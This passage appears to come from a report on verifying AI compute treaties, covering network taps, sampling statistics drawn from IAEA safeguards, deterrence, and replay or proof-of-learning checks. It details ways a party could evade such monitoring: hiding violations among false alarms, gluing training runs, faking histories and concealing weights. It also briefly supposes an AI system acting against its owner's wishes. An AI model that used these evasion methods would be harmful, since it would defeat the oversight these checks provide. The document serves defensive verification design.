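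One alternative is to limit the speed of traffic that a verifier cannot read. If the links between groups of chips are slow enough, the chips can still serve a model but cannot exchange data fast enough to train one together. According to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, experiments with AI chips showed that such limits separate training from inference, and Amodo has prototyped them for individual server trays with programmable network cards. Such a limit would not reveal which model a rack was running.

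### Timing a machine's memory

Memory probes are another way to learn about equipment whose internal cables the verifier can't reach. The verifier requests a randomly chosen piece of the data that the prover claims to hold in a machine's memory, then times the answer. If the machine has to fetch the data from elsewhere, the answer arrives late.

According to Cankaya, a machine takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds to read its own working memory and 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds to fetch data from another server over a fast network. The delay added by the machine's network card can vary by tens to a few hundred nanoseconds from one answer to the next. On carefully tuned equipment, the delay caused by a fetch would be about ten times this variation, but only if the probe sits right beside the server's own network connection.

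The number of probes a site needs therefore depends on how precisely the verifier wants to locate the data. One probe at the connection to a rack of 72 chips might be enough to establish that the data is somewhere in the rack, but identifying the server would require a probe next to each one. Cankaya expects one probe per rack-scale unit to cost far less than the hardware it monitors, but calls a system with one per server expensive. The taps already record precise times, so with a small modification they might replace the probes at some network positions.

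Cankaya gives no price for a probe. If one cost $10,000, like a complete network tap, putting one on each 72-chip rack would add about 0.3 percent to the rack's stand-in price of $3.35 million. Putting one on each eight-chip server, priced at $46,500 per chip, would add about 2.7 percent. The percentage is higher because each probe would cover one-ninth as many chips.

The cheap version of the probe is still an expectation, because Cankaya knows of no demonstration in which a probe on the network distinguished one AI server's memory from another's. Most earlier experiments placed the probe inside the machine or on a dedicated cable next to it. The party being checked might also move the data into place before the probe's question arrives, or recompute it fast enough to answer on time.

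### Could factories make enough of them?

Cankaya also considers what it would take to tap every AI data center in the world. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to about 15 million H100s, or 58,600 pods, and expects them to reach the equivalent of about 100 million H100s by 2027.

Edge taps would be easy to supply. Scaling up the Colossus 1 estimate to 15 million chips gives about 11,000 FPGAs and a parts bill of $66 million. Both figures would really be higher because small sites could not share equipment as efficiently, but Cankaya thinks factories probably make a few million suitable FPGAs each year.

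Equipment for sampling the traffic between pods is much harder to supply because each pod needs an optical circuit switch. Manufacturers made about 10,000 of these switches in 2023, and one forecast puts production above 50,000 a year by 2029. The present stock of chips would need 58,600 switches. Cankaya's own total is 390,600, which matches the 100 million chips expected by 2027, although the note introduces the calculation with the present stock. Making 390,600 switches at the 2029 rate would take almost eight years. Cankaya thinks production could grow faster if customers ordered more, since low demand seems to be the main limit.

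Cankaya expects edge taps to come first, storage taps to follow over months or about a year, and taps between pods to take several years unless governments treat the work as urgent. Even cheap equipment might not be available within weeks or months of an agreement, which is when Cankaya thinks it would be needed.

### Equipment that already works

Stock exchanges have used similar taps for years. Regulators require precise, complete records of trading because traders sometimes try to conceal what they did. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, installed 60 Arista devices in Frankfurt to copy its network traffic and timestamp each packet. Some of Arista's competitors sell taps for links of up to 400 gigabits a second. The edge taps for Colossus 1 would require 150 processors, so the scale is not extraordinary.

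The comparison with stock exchanges supports the estimates of speed and price. It is weaker evidence about security, because an exchange controls both its network and its taps. In an AI agreement, the owner of the building may be trying to defeat the equipment with a government's help. A network card made by the German company Infodas is a closer precedent, although it too protects an owner who trusts it. Germany and NATO have approved the card for information classified as secret. Infodas buys an ordinary FPGA and configures its circuits in a secure facility, so a saboteur at the chip factory does not know what the chip will do.

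Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested one part of a treaty tap. Engineers sent traffic over a real 400-gigabit link to a Dell server with a 32-core processor to see whether the server could hash each packet as it arrived. It could for packets of at least 1,500 bytes. The fastest algorithm needed 48 of the processor's 64 threads at 1,500 bytes, while 16 were enough at 4,096 bytes. The server could not keep up with packets of 512 bytes or less, and the equipment generating the smallest packets could not fill the link either.

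A programmable network card would have been more convenient. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (Cankaya) describes a debate at an AI verification workshop over whether demonstration taps should use such cards, which are easier to experiment with, or FPGAs, which are more secure. Amodo tried Nvidia's BlueField-3 card, which is sold for 400-gigabit links, but it could hash only about 162 gigabits a second because moving every packet out of its memory and back in used all the available memory bandwidth. Amodo concluded that the card was not viable.

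Each link therefore needs one fairly large server, and the servers for the 150 links in the Colossus 1 estimate would fill about seven standard racks. They would work for a demonstration, but they are much larger than the compact $5,000 processor in Cankaya's budget. Amodo plans to try an FPGA next. The FPGA is the main component in the cost estimates, and it has not yet had a test of this kind.

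The choice of hash also affects the result. Amodo's fastest algorithms, SipHash and AES-GMAC, use a secret key. Cankaya's design requires the prover to recompute the tap's hashes, so the prover would need this key. But anyone with the AES-GMAC key can construct different data with the same hash, so the prover could later present false records. BLAKE3, which needs no secret key, kept up with the link only when packets were 9,000 bytes long. Amodo did not test SHA-3, the algorithm in Cankaya's estimate, at full speed.

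Amodo's experiments also show that the list of hashes can become large. A 400-gigabit link can carry 595 million of the smallest packets every second. At that rate, 64-bit hashes would be too short, because two different packets could be expected to share one after about nine seconds. Hashes of 128 bits avoid this problem, but on a full link carrying 1,500-byte packets they would take up about 45 terabytes per day. Hashing packets in groups of 100 would reduce this to less than half a terabyte, though the two parties would have to agree on the group size.

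Amodo's pilot on a rack of H200 chips is meant to combine taps with replay. *Fides*, an open-source software simulation of a tap, summarizes Amodo's progress report on the wider engineering effort. The report covers 17 workstreams needed for a US-Chinese slowdown of the type proposed in *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. According to *Fides*, Amodo classed four as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one, memory wiping, as uncertain. These add up to 18, so at least one count must be wrong, but most of the work either had not started or was not on track. Work on new types of tap had not started, and devices for removing hidden signals were not on track.

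### Costs missing from the estimates

Cankaya's prices cover only parts. They leave out enclosures, power supplies, the technicians who install the taps, and the tests that would convince two governments to trust the equipment. They also leave out guards, who are needed because a tap is useless if someone can run another cable around it. Cankaya lists secure installation and power supply among the questions that engineers have yet to answer.

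For edge taps, labor could easily cost more than the equipment. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people. At $100,000 each per year, the post would cost $500,000 a year, more than half the price of all the edge-tap parts at Colossus 1, and a site of that size would need more than one post. Even so, the edge system could cost 100 times as much as its parts and still be less than 1 percent of the site's price.

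Storage taps and taps between pods leave much less room for other costs. Their parts already cost 0.5 to 1.0 percent, so if installation and testing cost the same amount, the total would be 1 to 2 percent. That would exceed the ideal but stay well below the 10 percent that Cankaya expects companies and governments to accept.

Failures could add to the cost throughout the life of the equipment. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centers showing that some optical links already receive much less light than others. A splitter that diverts 10 percent of the light would cause some of the weakest links to fail, and lasers dim as they age. In a large training run, a momentary fault on one link can interrupt work on many pods. Cankaya expects a measurable increase in failures, but there is no estimate yet of how many more would occur or how much computing time they would waste.

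## How can a small random sample give assurance about a whole fleet?

Replaying everything would take roughly a second data center, so the verifier checks only a random sample of the recorded work. The assurance this gives depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on how much work the data center does.

Suppose that a share p of all requests breaks the rules and the verifier picks one request at random. The chance that this request is clean is 1 − p. If the verifier picks n requests independently, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. The detection probability, which is the chance of finding at least one violation, is therefore:

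detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of requests break the rules, one random check has a 1 percent chance of finding a violation. A hundred checks have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, and 300 checks have a 95 percent chance.

The verifier can also use the formula to work out what a run of clean checks rules out. If more than about 1 percent of requests broke the rules, 300 checks would all come back clean less than 5 percent of the time. So 300 clean checks rule out a violating share above about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. In general, n clean checks rule out a share above about 3/n, so 3,000 rule out a share above about 0.1 percent. For 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so ruling out a share above 0.1 percent takes about 4,600 checks.

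Cankaya gives these figures, which assume that a check never misses a violation:

| Checks, all clean | Share ruled out at 95% confidence | Chance of detecting a 1% share | Chance of detecting a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 2.95% | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | above 0.99% | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | above 0.30% | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | above 0.10% | almost 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | above 0.03% | almost 100% | 99.995% |

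The formula does not include the size of the fleet. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 GPUs (the most common type of AI chip) that answers about 17 billion requests a day. A sample of 3,000 requests covers one in 5.7 million. It can still detect a violating share of 0.1 percent, because that share would amount to 17 million violations a day.

The 95 percent is the chance that this method would catch a prover who cheated that much. It is not the probability that a particular prover is honest, because that also depends on what the verifier knew beforehand.

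The chance of detection rises over time if the prover keeps cheating. With 300 checks a day, the verifier has a 26 percent chance of detecting a 0.1 percent share on any one day and a 95 percent chance over ten days.

### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with containers of uranium and plutonium. They need to know whether a plant still has all the material in its records, and measuring every container would take too long. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, gives this formula in its safeguards glossary:

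n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of containers, and β is the risk inspectors will accept of missing a theft. D is the smallest number of containers a thief would have to empty to obtain a chosen amount of material, which the agency calls the goal amount. Inspectors calculate D by dividing the goal amount by the average contents of a container and rounding up.

The agency's technical manual, IAEA (1982), applies the formula to a fuel plant with 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kilograms of uranium. The inspectors want a 95 percent chance of noticing the loss of 1,500 kilograms. A thief would have to empty 75 containers to take that much, so the inspectors must check 470 containers, or about 4 percent. Another plant has 360 containers, each holding 0.375 kilograms of plutonium. There the inspectors want to notice the loss of 8 kilograms, which would fill just over 21 containers, so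 they must check 48, or 13 percent.

Unlike the simpler formula, this one accounts for inspectors not checking the same container twice. It is still an approximation, but according to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the exact calculation never reduces the sample by more than three items in any case that matters for safeguards.

The same formula applies to AI records. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance of detecting a violation in two cases: when violations make up 1 percent of all records, and when there are ten violations regardless of the number of records.

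| Records in total | Checks if 1% are violations | Checks if 10 are violations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 259 | 259 |
| 10,000 | 296 | 2,589 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 258,866 |

As the number of records grows, the number of checks needed levels off at 300 if violations make up a fixed percentage of the records, but it grows almost in proportion to the records if the number of violations is fixed.

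Nuclear inspectors look for the loss of a fixed amount of plutonium, because a bomb needs the same quantity whatever the plant's size. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes how the agency's advisers turned the general aim of safeguards into four quantities: how much material matters, how soon inspectors should notice a loss, how likely they should be to notice it, and how often they may raise a false alarm. The advisers submitted numerical estimates in 1977.

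AI verification has no agreed threshold comparable to the 8 kilograms of plutonium used in nuclear safeguards. Cankaya asks readers of the draft how much covert computing would matter and whether defeating a slowdown would require several secret training runs.

### What 0.1 percent of a large fleet can do

Even a limit of 0.1 percent amounts to 200 GPUs' worth of work in a fleet of 200,000. Over a year, that equals almost nine hours of computing by the whole fleet.

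Two hundred GPUs would fall below the scale that Baker and colleagues want to oversee, which starts at thousands of chips. But the world's AI chips are equivalent to about 15 million H100s, and 0.1 percent of that would be 15,000. A limit that is adequate for one data center could therefore allow a serious violation across a whole country.

To keep the limit at 200 GPUs in a fleet of 2 million, the verifier would have to rule out a share of 0.01 percent, which takes 30,000 checks. In general, the number of checks is about three times the size of the fleet divided by the amount of forbidden work the verifier can tolerate. Larger sites therefore lose the economy of scale they would have under a fixed percentage.

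A large number of checks may still be practical when each one is small. Cankaya's example fleet answers about 85,000 requests per GPU per day. To rule out even one GPU's worth of forbidden requests, the verifier would need about 600,000 checks a day. If replaying a request took as much computing as answering it, seven GPUs could do all the checks. If it took ten times as much, the verifier would need 70 GPUs, or 0.035 percent of the fleet. The growth in the number of checks matters more for zero-knowledge proofs, which take far more computing per check.

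A prover with several data centers might try to spread violations thinly among them. The IAEA manual describes a thief who spreads a theft this way in a plant with seven groups of containers. Inspectors choose the sample for each group as if all 1,500 kilograms might go missing from that group alone. In one example, the thief takes material from five groups and has a 30 to 85 percent chance of escaping detection in each, but only a 4.4 percent chance of escaping it in all five. The manual also calculates, using game theory, the best sample sizes against a thief who splits the theft in the most favorable way, and they are almost the same as those from the simpler method.

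### Requests, tokens or chip-hours

The percentages also depend on what the verifier counts. If the verifier draws requests at random, a ten-word question is as likely to come up as a book-length document.

Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 requests involve 500 tokens each and the remaining one involves 500,000. The long requests account for half of all the tokens, but a random sample of 300 requests has only a 26 percent chance of including even one of them. The verifier could instead draw 300 tokens at random and check the request each belongs to. About 150 of the draws would land on long requests, although these would take more computing to replay.

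Containers of nuclear material also vary in how much they hold, but the IAEA's formula assumes that all the containers in a group hold the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models the case where the amounts differ and the plant's operator empties as few containers as possible. If some containers are unusually full, the operator can take the same amount from fewer containers, so a random sample is less likely to include an emptied one. A prover could likewise put forbidden work into a few very long requests.

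Cankaya prefers to check single forward passes rather than whole answers, because the verifier can make more checks when each one is smaller. If each answer contains 1,000 tokens, 300 answers contain 300,000 tokens. Checking 300 answers rules out a violating share above 1 percent of answers, whereas checking 300,000 tokens drawn independently rules out a share above 0.001 percent of tokens. The real advantage would be smaller, because reproducing a token requires processing the text before it. The draws have to be independent because a thousand tokens from one answer provide little evidence about any other answer.

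The taps also limit this choice. Without the prover's manifest, the verifier could not tell where an answer begins or ends, so it would have to challenge stretches of traffic long enough to contain complete objects.

Sampling requests or tokens is a poor way to find hidden training. If 200 GPUs in Cankaya's fleet secretly trained a model, they would use 0.1 percent of the chip-hours but might answer no requests, in which case checking more requests would not find them. The verifier could instead sample chip-hours and ask the prover what the chip was doing during each one. The verifier would also need independent evidence that the prover's account was complete, such as a test of what is in the chip's memory.

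### Checks that make mistakes

So far, every check has recognized a violation when it came across one. The IAEA's glossary treats selecting a defective item and recognizing the defect as separate probabilities. If a check recognizes a share s of the violations it examines, called its sensitivity, the formula becomes:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − s × p)^n

If the checks have a sensitivity of 50 percent, the verifier needs about 600 of them instead of 300 to rule out a 1 percent share. If the sensitivity is 90 percent, it needs about 333.

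Subtle violations are harder to recognize, but the prover may need more of them. In the IAEA manual's uranium example, a crude instrument can miss the loss of less than 20 percent of a container's contents. A thief who stays below that limit has to steal from at least 375 containers instead of 75, so checking 96 containers with a more accurate instrument is enough. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann's *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination* extends this to a series of instruments, with more sensitive instruments used on smaller samples. An AI verifier could similarly run a low-compute test on many answers and an exact replay on a few.

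These calculations assume that each check has an independent chance of missing a violation. But a prover might find a trick that evades every check, and Cankaya points out that attackers can practice in secret on copies of the equipment. If there is a 10 percent chance that the prover has such a trick, the detection probability cannot exceed 90 percent, however many checks the verifier makes.

Checks can also raise false alarms. If an honest prover undergoes n = 3,000 checks, each with a false-alarm rate, f, of 0.1 percent, the verifier should expect n × f = 3 false alarms and has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. The same number of perfect checks would also have a 95 percent chance of catching a prover who broke the rules in 0.1 percent of requests, so a single alarm is weak evidence of cheating.

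If the prover breaks the rules in 0.1 percent of requests and the checks recognize 90 percent of violations, the verifier should expect 2.7 real alarms and 3 false ones, or 5.7 in total. To keep the risk of accusing an honest prover below 5 percent, the verifier can make an accusation only after at least seven alarms. The cheating prover would cause that many only about 35 percent of the time. Raising this to 95 percent would take roughly 19,000 checks, more than six times as many.

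Repeating a check that gave a suspicious result may help. The IAEA distinguishes random errors, which inspectors can reduce by repeating a measurement, from systematic errors, which they can't reduce that way. If a cosmic ray flipped a bit during a replay, a second replay would almost certainly clear the prover. But if the screening software misclassifies an innocent answer as forbidden, it will probably do so again.

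The IAEA gives 1 percent as an example of a very small false-alarm probability for its own tests. At that rate, a million AI checks a day would produce 10,000 false alarms, and even a rate of 0.1 percent would produce 1,000. The rate for individual AI checks would have to be much lower, or people would have to investigate thousands of alarms a day.

### How many violations before the first catch?

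The sampling rate also determines how many violations a prover can expect to have committed by the time one is caught. If the verifier checks a fraction q of all records, each violation has a chance q of being in the sample. Assuming perfect checks, the average number of violations up to and including the first one caught is 1/q, which is 100 at a sampling rate of 1 percent.

If a replay server has 1 percent of a data center's computing power, and replaying a request takes ten times as much computing as answering it did, the server can check only 0.1 percent of the work, or an average of one request in 1,000.

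The actual number of violations before the first detection could be much lower or higher. At a sampling rate of 0.1 percent, the verifier has a 5 percent chance of catching at least one of the first 51 violations, an even chance of catching at least one of the first 693, and a 5 percent chance of catching none of the first 2,995.

The amount of computing involved depends on how much work each record covers. In Cankaya's example fleet, a single GPU could answer 1,000 requests in about 17 minutes. With only 3,000 checks a day for the whole fleet, the average would be 5.7 million requests, or 67 days' work for one GPU. Both amounts are small for a fleet of 200,000 GPUs. But if each record covered a day of training on a 256-chip pod, 1,000 violations would amount to 256,000 GPU-days. The agreement therefore has to set both a sampling rate and a limit on how much computing one record can cover.

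### Why the records have to come before the draw

A prover who knew which records the verifier would examine could keep those records clean and cheat in all the others. The parties must therefore draw the sample only after the taps have sent out their hashes.

The same reasoning applies to the manifest. If the prover commits to it before the draw, it has to explain all the traffic without knowing which explanations the verifier will test. Otherwise, the prover could wait for the draw and then look for innocent explanations of just the selected traffic.

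The prover must also be held responsible for missing records. If an agreement excused missing data for 1 percent of challenges, a prover who broke the rules in 1 percent of requests could claim to have lost exactly those records. In Cankaya's design, the prover fails a challenge if the data is missing or doesn't match its hash.

The draw needs to be unpredictable to the verifier as well. A verifier that could choose freely might keep selecting records from one important customer or from a new model it wanted to study. The prover would have good reason to object, even though the evaluation environment is supposed to release only a verdict. The verifier may still want to challenge particular records after a whistleblower's tip, but it can't count those checks as part of the random sample.

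The two parties could select the records by adapting the coin-flip protocol that Cankaya and colleagues propose for packet headers, combining a secret number from each party to make the draw. The agreement would need to treat a refusal to reveal a number as a failed challenge. Otherwise, the party that revealed last could work out the selection and back out if it disliked the result.

### An adversary who does not want to be caught

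A sample can miss a violation, so the system also relies on the prover's fear of getting caught. This idea comes from cryptography, where designers often have to choose between weak protection, which assumes that everyone follows the procedure but tries to learn more than they should, and strong but usually slow protection, which assumes that people will do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell propose an assumption between these two, a "covert adversary" who is willing to cheat but does not want others to find out.

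Their definition includes a "deterrence factor", the minimum chance that the honest parties notice an attempt to cheat. In their basic procedure, one party prepares two encrypted copies of a calculation and the other opens one of them at random to check it. The deterrence factor is one half with two copies and rises to nine tenths with ten.

Aumann and Lindell accept that some attempts to cheat a procedure of this kind will succeed. They point out that someone who cheats only 1 percent of the time cannot be caught more than 1 percent of the time. Their guarantee therefore applies to each attempt to cheat, not to the adversary's behavior as a whole.

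Cankaya applies the idea to treaties. The prover has no reason to cheat if:

detection probability × penalty > gain from cheating

If the detection probability is 95 percent, the penalty needs to be only slightly larger than the gain to deter cheating. At 26 percent it has to be almost four times as large as the gain, and at 1 percent, 100 times as large. Cankaya does not estimate the penalty or the gain, and both would be hard to measure for a government that believed secret AI development would give it a decisive advantage.

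The penalty also has to come soon enough. Suppose the sampling rate is 0.1 percent and the first catch immediately ends the cheating. The prover then commits an average of 1,000 violations by the time it is caught, so the penalty has to exceed the gain from 1,000 violations. If the verifier checks the records only months later, the prover may have committed millions by then. Once detection is almost certain, further violations increase the gain but hardly increase the expected penalty, so a fixed penalty might deter a little cheating but not a lot.

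Cankaya acknowledges that the consequences would have to come in time, and suggests adding more detection methods until cheating is no longer worth the risk. Two independent methods that each catch half of all attempts would together catch three quarters.

### Objections from readers of the draft

Several readers of Cankaya's draft doubted that deterrence would work as described. One argued that the AI programs meant to screen answers for forbidden uses would raise many false alarms, which a cheating prover could use to persuade the verifier to ignore alarms about real violations. Another added that the prover would not need to avoid the sample, because it could keep its violations within the normal level of false alarms until the verifier got used to dismissing the alarms.

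The false-alarm arithmetic supports this objection, because a verifier who expects three alarms from an honest prover cannot conclude much from five or six. The draft says that deterrence weakens if the prover can blame a detected violation on a malfunction, and it calls for tests to find out what causes false alarms and an agreed procedure for investigating them. But the second reader replied that the false-alarm rate limits what an investigation could establish, whoever conducts it. The objection is strongest for judgments about how people use a model, and weaker for factual questions with far less room for error, such as whether a model is on an approved list.

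*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) studies a related problem in cyberwarfare. In its model, a defender receives an unreliable signal about which of several possible attackers carried out an attack, and wants to retaliate only against that one. An attacker who becomes more aggressive also becomes more suspect. Faulty equipment could have a similar effect in an AI agreement, because the more often it fails, the less suspicion each anomaly casts on the prover.

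One critic accepted Cankaya's point that most inference software already gives the same result each time under fixed conditions, but argued that training remains harder to sample because each step depends on the state left by the steps before it. To check step 50,000, a verifier needs the model as it stood after step 49,999, so the prover must either have saved it or recreate it from an earlier copy. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

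Another reader thought the prover would have too much influence over the sampling procedure, including how the taps group traffic into hashes and how many faults the agreement would excuse. Cankaya's draft requires both parties to agree on these rules in advance, and committing to the records before a joint random draw would remove much of the prover's opportunity to exploit them. A generous allowance for faults could still hide real violations.

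The same reader pointed out that a dangerous AI system might not behave like a covert adversary. Deterrence works only if the cheater cares about what happens after getting caught. An AI system acting against its owner's wishes might not care, and an honest prover could run it on approved hardware without knowing that anything was wrong. The hashes would match and the replay would succeed, because the system did produce the recorded output. The system would be detected only if the screening software recognized the output as harmful.

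Finally, a reader objected that governments could work with their own companies to build data centers the verifier knew nothing about, so the two sides would need a chip-tracking method they both trusted. Cankaya agreed that this problem is very important but left it outside the design. Cankaya expects the solutions to be more political than technical.

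## How does checking work after a computation has finished?

In Cankaya's design, the taps commit the prover to a record of the edge traffic as it happens, but a challenge may come months later.

### From the tap to the verdict

The tap sends its hashes without timestamps because the last digits of a very precise time could carry a hidden message. Each party therefore keeps its own record of when the hashes arrive.

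Cankaya suggests that the prover could keep two versions of the manifest, which lists what the hashes cover. The private version contains the tokens, perhaps with condensed samples of the intermediate numbers behind them. The public version gives the verifier only a label for each series of hashes, such as "answer to a prompt" or "file download". The verifier can then choose to challenge answers instead of downloads.

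A challenge goes through seven steps:

1. The verifier sends the chosen hashes into the evaluation environment over a link that works in one direction only.
2. The prover supplies the traffic behind those hashes, the matching manifest entries and the settings needed to repeat the work.
3. Computers belonging to each party reassemble the traffic into requests, answers and files, and check these against the hashes and the manifest.
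4. The computers replay the declared computation.
5. They screen the work against the agreement. They check whether it was inference or training, whether the model was on the approved list, and whether the output shows a forbidden use.
6. They compare their verdicts with one another.
7. If the verdicts agree, the environment releases the result to both parties. Normally this is just the list of hashes that passed. If there is a violation, the result can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

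Matching hashes show that the prover has handed over the traffic that crossed the cable, while replaying the work shows that the declared model produces that traffic. Suppose a prover declares an approved model but runs a forbidden one. If the prover stores the forbidden model's answers accurately, the hashes will match, but the replay will fail because the approved model would give different answers.

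The computers also have to be able to read the traffic. According to Cankaya, AI companies usually decrypt their customers' messages before these reach the data center, so the tap often records plain text. Where the traffic is still encrypted, the prover has to store the keys as well. Confidential computing can make this impossible, because it may hide the keys even from the owner of the machines and discard them when a session ends. An agreement might therefore have to ban it on tapped cables.

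### When a check fails

A challenge fails if the data is missing or altered, so the prover needs backups. If broken drives destroyed 0.1 percent of an honest prover's records, about three out of 3,000 challenges would fail. A second copy of everything would prevent most of these failures but double the cost of storage.

A replay that gives a different result is harder to interpret. The prover may have declared false settings or a computation other than the one it ran, or there may have been a technical fault, such as a rounding difference between chips. Cankaya calls for an investigation in each case.

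If the two parties' computers produce different results, the environment releases nothing and the parties investigate. The verifier could still use this to leak information, by programming its computer to give a wrong result whenever it detects something of interest. Each deliberate fault would pass one bit to the verifier, so the parties have to agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate.

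Cankaya does not specify how to conduct an investigation, because this is partly a political question. Cankaya asks only for a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that reliably ends by identifying either an error or deliberate cheating. The draft cites the mistaken American assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical signs. Until someone writes such a procedure, missing or altered data is the only failure with a definite consequence.

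### How much does the prover have to store?

If each 32-byte hash covers 100 packets of 1,500 bytes, the hashes of the answers from a site with 200,000 GPUs total about 1.4 terabytes a day.

The traffic itself takes up far more space. At 96 megabytes a second, one pod produces about 8.3 terabytes a day, and the site's roughly 780 pods together produce about 6,500 terabytes.

Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 retail price of $90 for a 2-terabyte solid-state drive, or $45 per terabyte. The table uses this price and compares the storage cost with Colossus 1's $9.3 billion. The storage cost covers one copy of the data and leaves out the servers that hold the drives, their electricity and their replacements.

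| What the prover keeps | Whole site, per day | Drives for 30 days of records | Drives for a year of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers as sent, 250 bytes per token | 6.5 PB | $8.7 million (0.09%) | $106 million (1.1%) |
| Prompts and answers as bare text, 4 bytes per token | 0.22 PB | $0.3 million (0.003%) | $3.7 million (0.04%) |
| Answers as bare text, 4 bytes per token | 0.10 PB | $0.14 million (0.002%) | $1.7 million (0.02%) |
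| Edge traffic at 100 times the volume of answers | 650 PB | $875 million (9.4%) | $10.6 billion (114%) |

Keeping only the answers' tokens makes the record about 60 times smaller, because most of the 250 bytes are labels and identifiers that the software repeats with each token. If the prover also keeps the prompts, the record is still about 30 times smaller. That figure counts prompt text that the pod processed for an earlier request, so the prover could save more space by storing repeated passages once.

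However, a prover that answers a challenge from tokens alone has to rebuild the labels around each token and divide the result into the same packets as before. Ordinary networking software divides the same data differently from one run to the next, but Cankaya reports that unpublished research has demonstrated software that always sends identical packets. Compressing the traffic losslessly would be simpler, since the labels are so repetitive, though the prover would still need to record where each packet began.

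The last row of the table matters more than the saving from tokens. Edge taps stay cheap even if traffic is 100 times the volume of the answers, but storing a month of that traffic would cost almost a thousand times as much as the taps. The real storage cost would probably be lower, because much of the extra traffic may be files that the prover keeps anyway, and one stored copy can account for many downloads. Measuring the traffic that crosses the edge of a working AI data center would settle this.

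Baker and colleagues estimate that storing data for a month, at 2 bytes per token, adds only about 0.01 percent to the cost of processing it with a large model. At 250 bytes per token, the same method gives about 2.4 percent. That figure is probably too high, because they assume that the chips run at their full theoretical speed and so underestimate the cost of computing.

Some organizations already keep complete copies of their network traffic. In guidance that applied until May 2026, the US government asked civilian agencies at the highest of four monitoring levels to keep theirs for 72 hours, according to Cankaya. Storing 72 hours of Colossus 1's answers would take about 19 petabytes, and the drives would cost about $875,000, almost exactly as much as the parts for the edge taps.

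### Why the prover can't keep internal traffic

The links from one pod to the others can carry 204.8 terabits a second. At full capacity, a day of traffic would fill 2.2 million terabytes of storage. The drives to hold it would cost about $100 million, or eight times the price of the pod.

The prover can't easily regenerate this traffic bit for bit either. Cankaya thinks that recording enough about the software and operating conditions might make this possible, but calls the idea speculative. The taps could store their samples instead. Each pod would produce 220 terabytes of samples a day, and the drives to hold them would cost nearly $10,000. Storing a month of samples would cost about $290,000, or 2.4 percent of the price of the pod. To keep the storage cost below 1 percent of that price, the verifier would have to check the samples within about 12 days.

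Storage traffic is also too large to copy in full. One pod's storage links carry about 17,000 terabytes a day at the average load Cankaya assumes. But most of this traffic is models, training data and checkpoints that already exist as files. As long as the prover keeps those files, it can produce the data behind a hash without storing another copy each time a chip reads it.

### Checking a training run

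Repeating an entire training run would take as much computing as the original. The prover can instead save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, along with the data and settings for the training between them. The verifier picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints at random, and the evaluation environment repeats the training from the first to the second. If the result matches the second checkpoint, the segment passes. Jia and colleagues introduced this method in 2021 as "proof-of-learning".

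Two years later, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the method to agreements between governments. (Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) In this proposal, software built into each AI chip briefly freezes the chip at random moments, copies the part of the model in the chip's memory to the prover's storage, and records a hash of the copy. If the moments were predictable, the prover could swap in a different model just before each copy.

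The prover also keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints. Inspectors later choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the prover must supply a transcript that leads to the exact weights that were hashed. Even one chip's part of a model contains millions of numbers that depend on the whole history of the run, so Shavit thinks it plausible that a prover could not find a false history that leads to the same weights.

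Suppose a prover has 100,000 chips and secretly uses about 3,800 of them for 30 days, enough for a run of about 10^25 operations. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a 95 percent chance of holding at least one. Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to examine about 63 chips every 30 days for a 90 percent chance of finding evidence of the run. With 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast, they would need to make about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, 232 could do the work, fewer than the 280 inspectors the nuclear agency had in 2021.

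Shavit's scheme depends on security features that many chips already in use lacked, and the verifier would have to trust the manufacturer's software. The later designs obtain similar evidence from outside the chip. Baker and colleagues suggest also requiring a replay to reproduce values that taps have recorded, so a false history would have to match both the traffic and the checkpoints.

#### Known ways to cheat

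In a "gluing" attack, the prover joins the records of two different runs and presents them as one. Every segment passes when replayed except the one that contains the join. If the verifier replays 1 percent of the segments, it has a 1 percent chance of picking that one. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend replaying a sample and also running tests that need little computation on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

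A prover might also choose the starting weights, or the order of the data, so that an invented history ends at the real model. Making both verifiably random would prevent this. But in some reinforcement learning, the model generates its own data during training, so nobody can shuffle the data beforehand. A verifier can also test whether a checkpoint has memorized the data that the prover declares, because models tend to memorize the data they were trained on most recently. If the checkpoint shows no trace of that data, the declaration is probably false.

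The prover could even submit "training" code that doesn't train anything. It might simply copy finished weights that someone has hidden in the data, and a replay would repeat the copying perfectly. One defense is to accept only code with the structure of real training, in which each new set of weights equals the old set plus a simple function of the gradients:

new weights = old weights + u(gradients so far)

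The verifier can limit u to a short program and recompute the gradients with its own code. Baker and colleagues note that these defenses have had only limited experimental testing and that attackers may find new methods.

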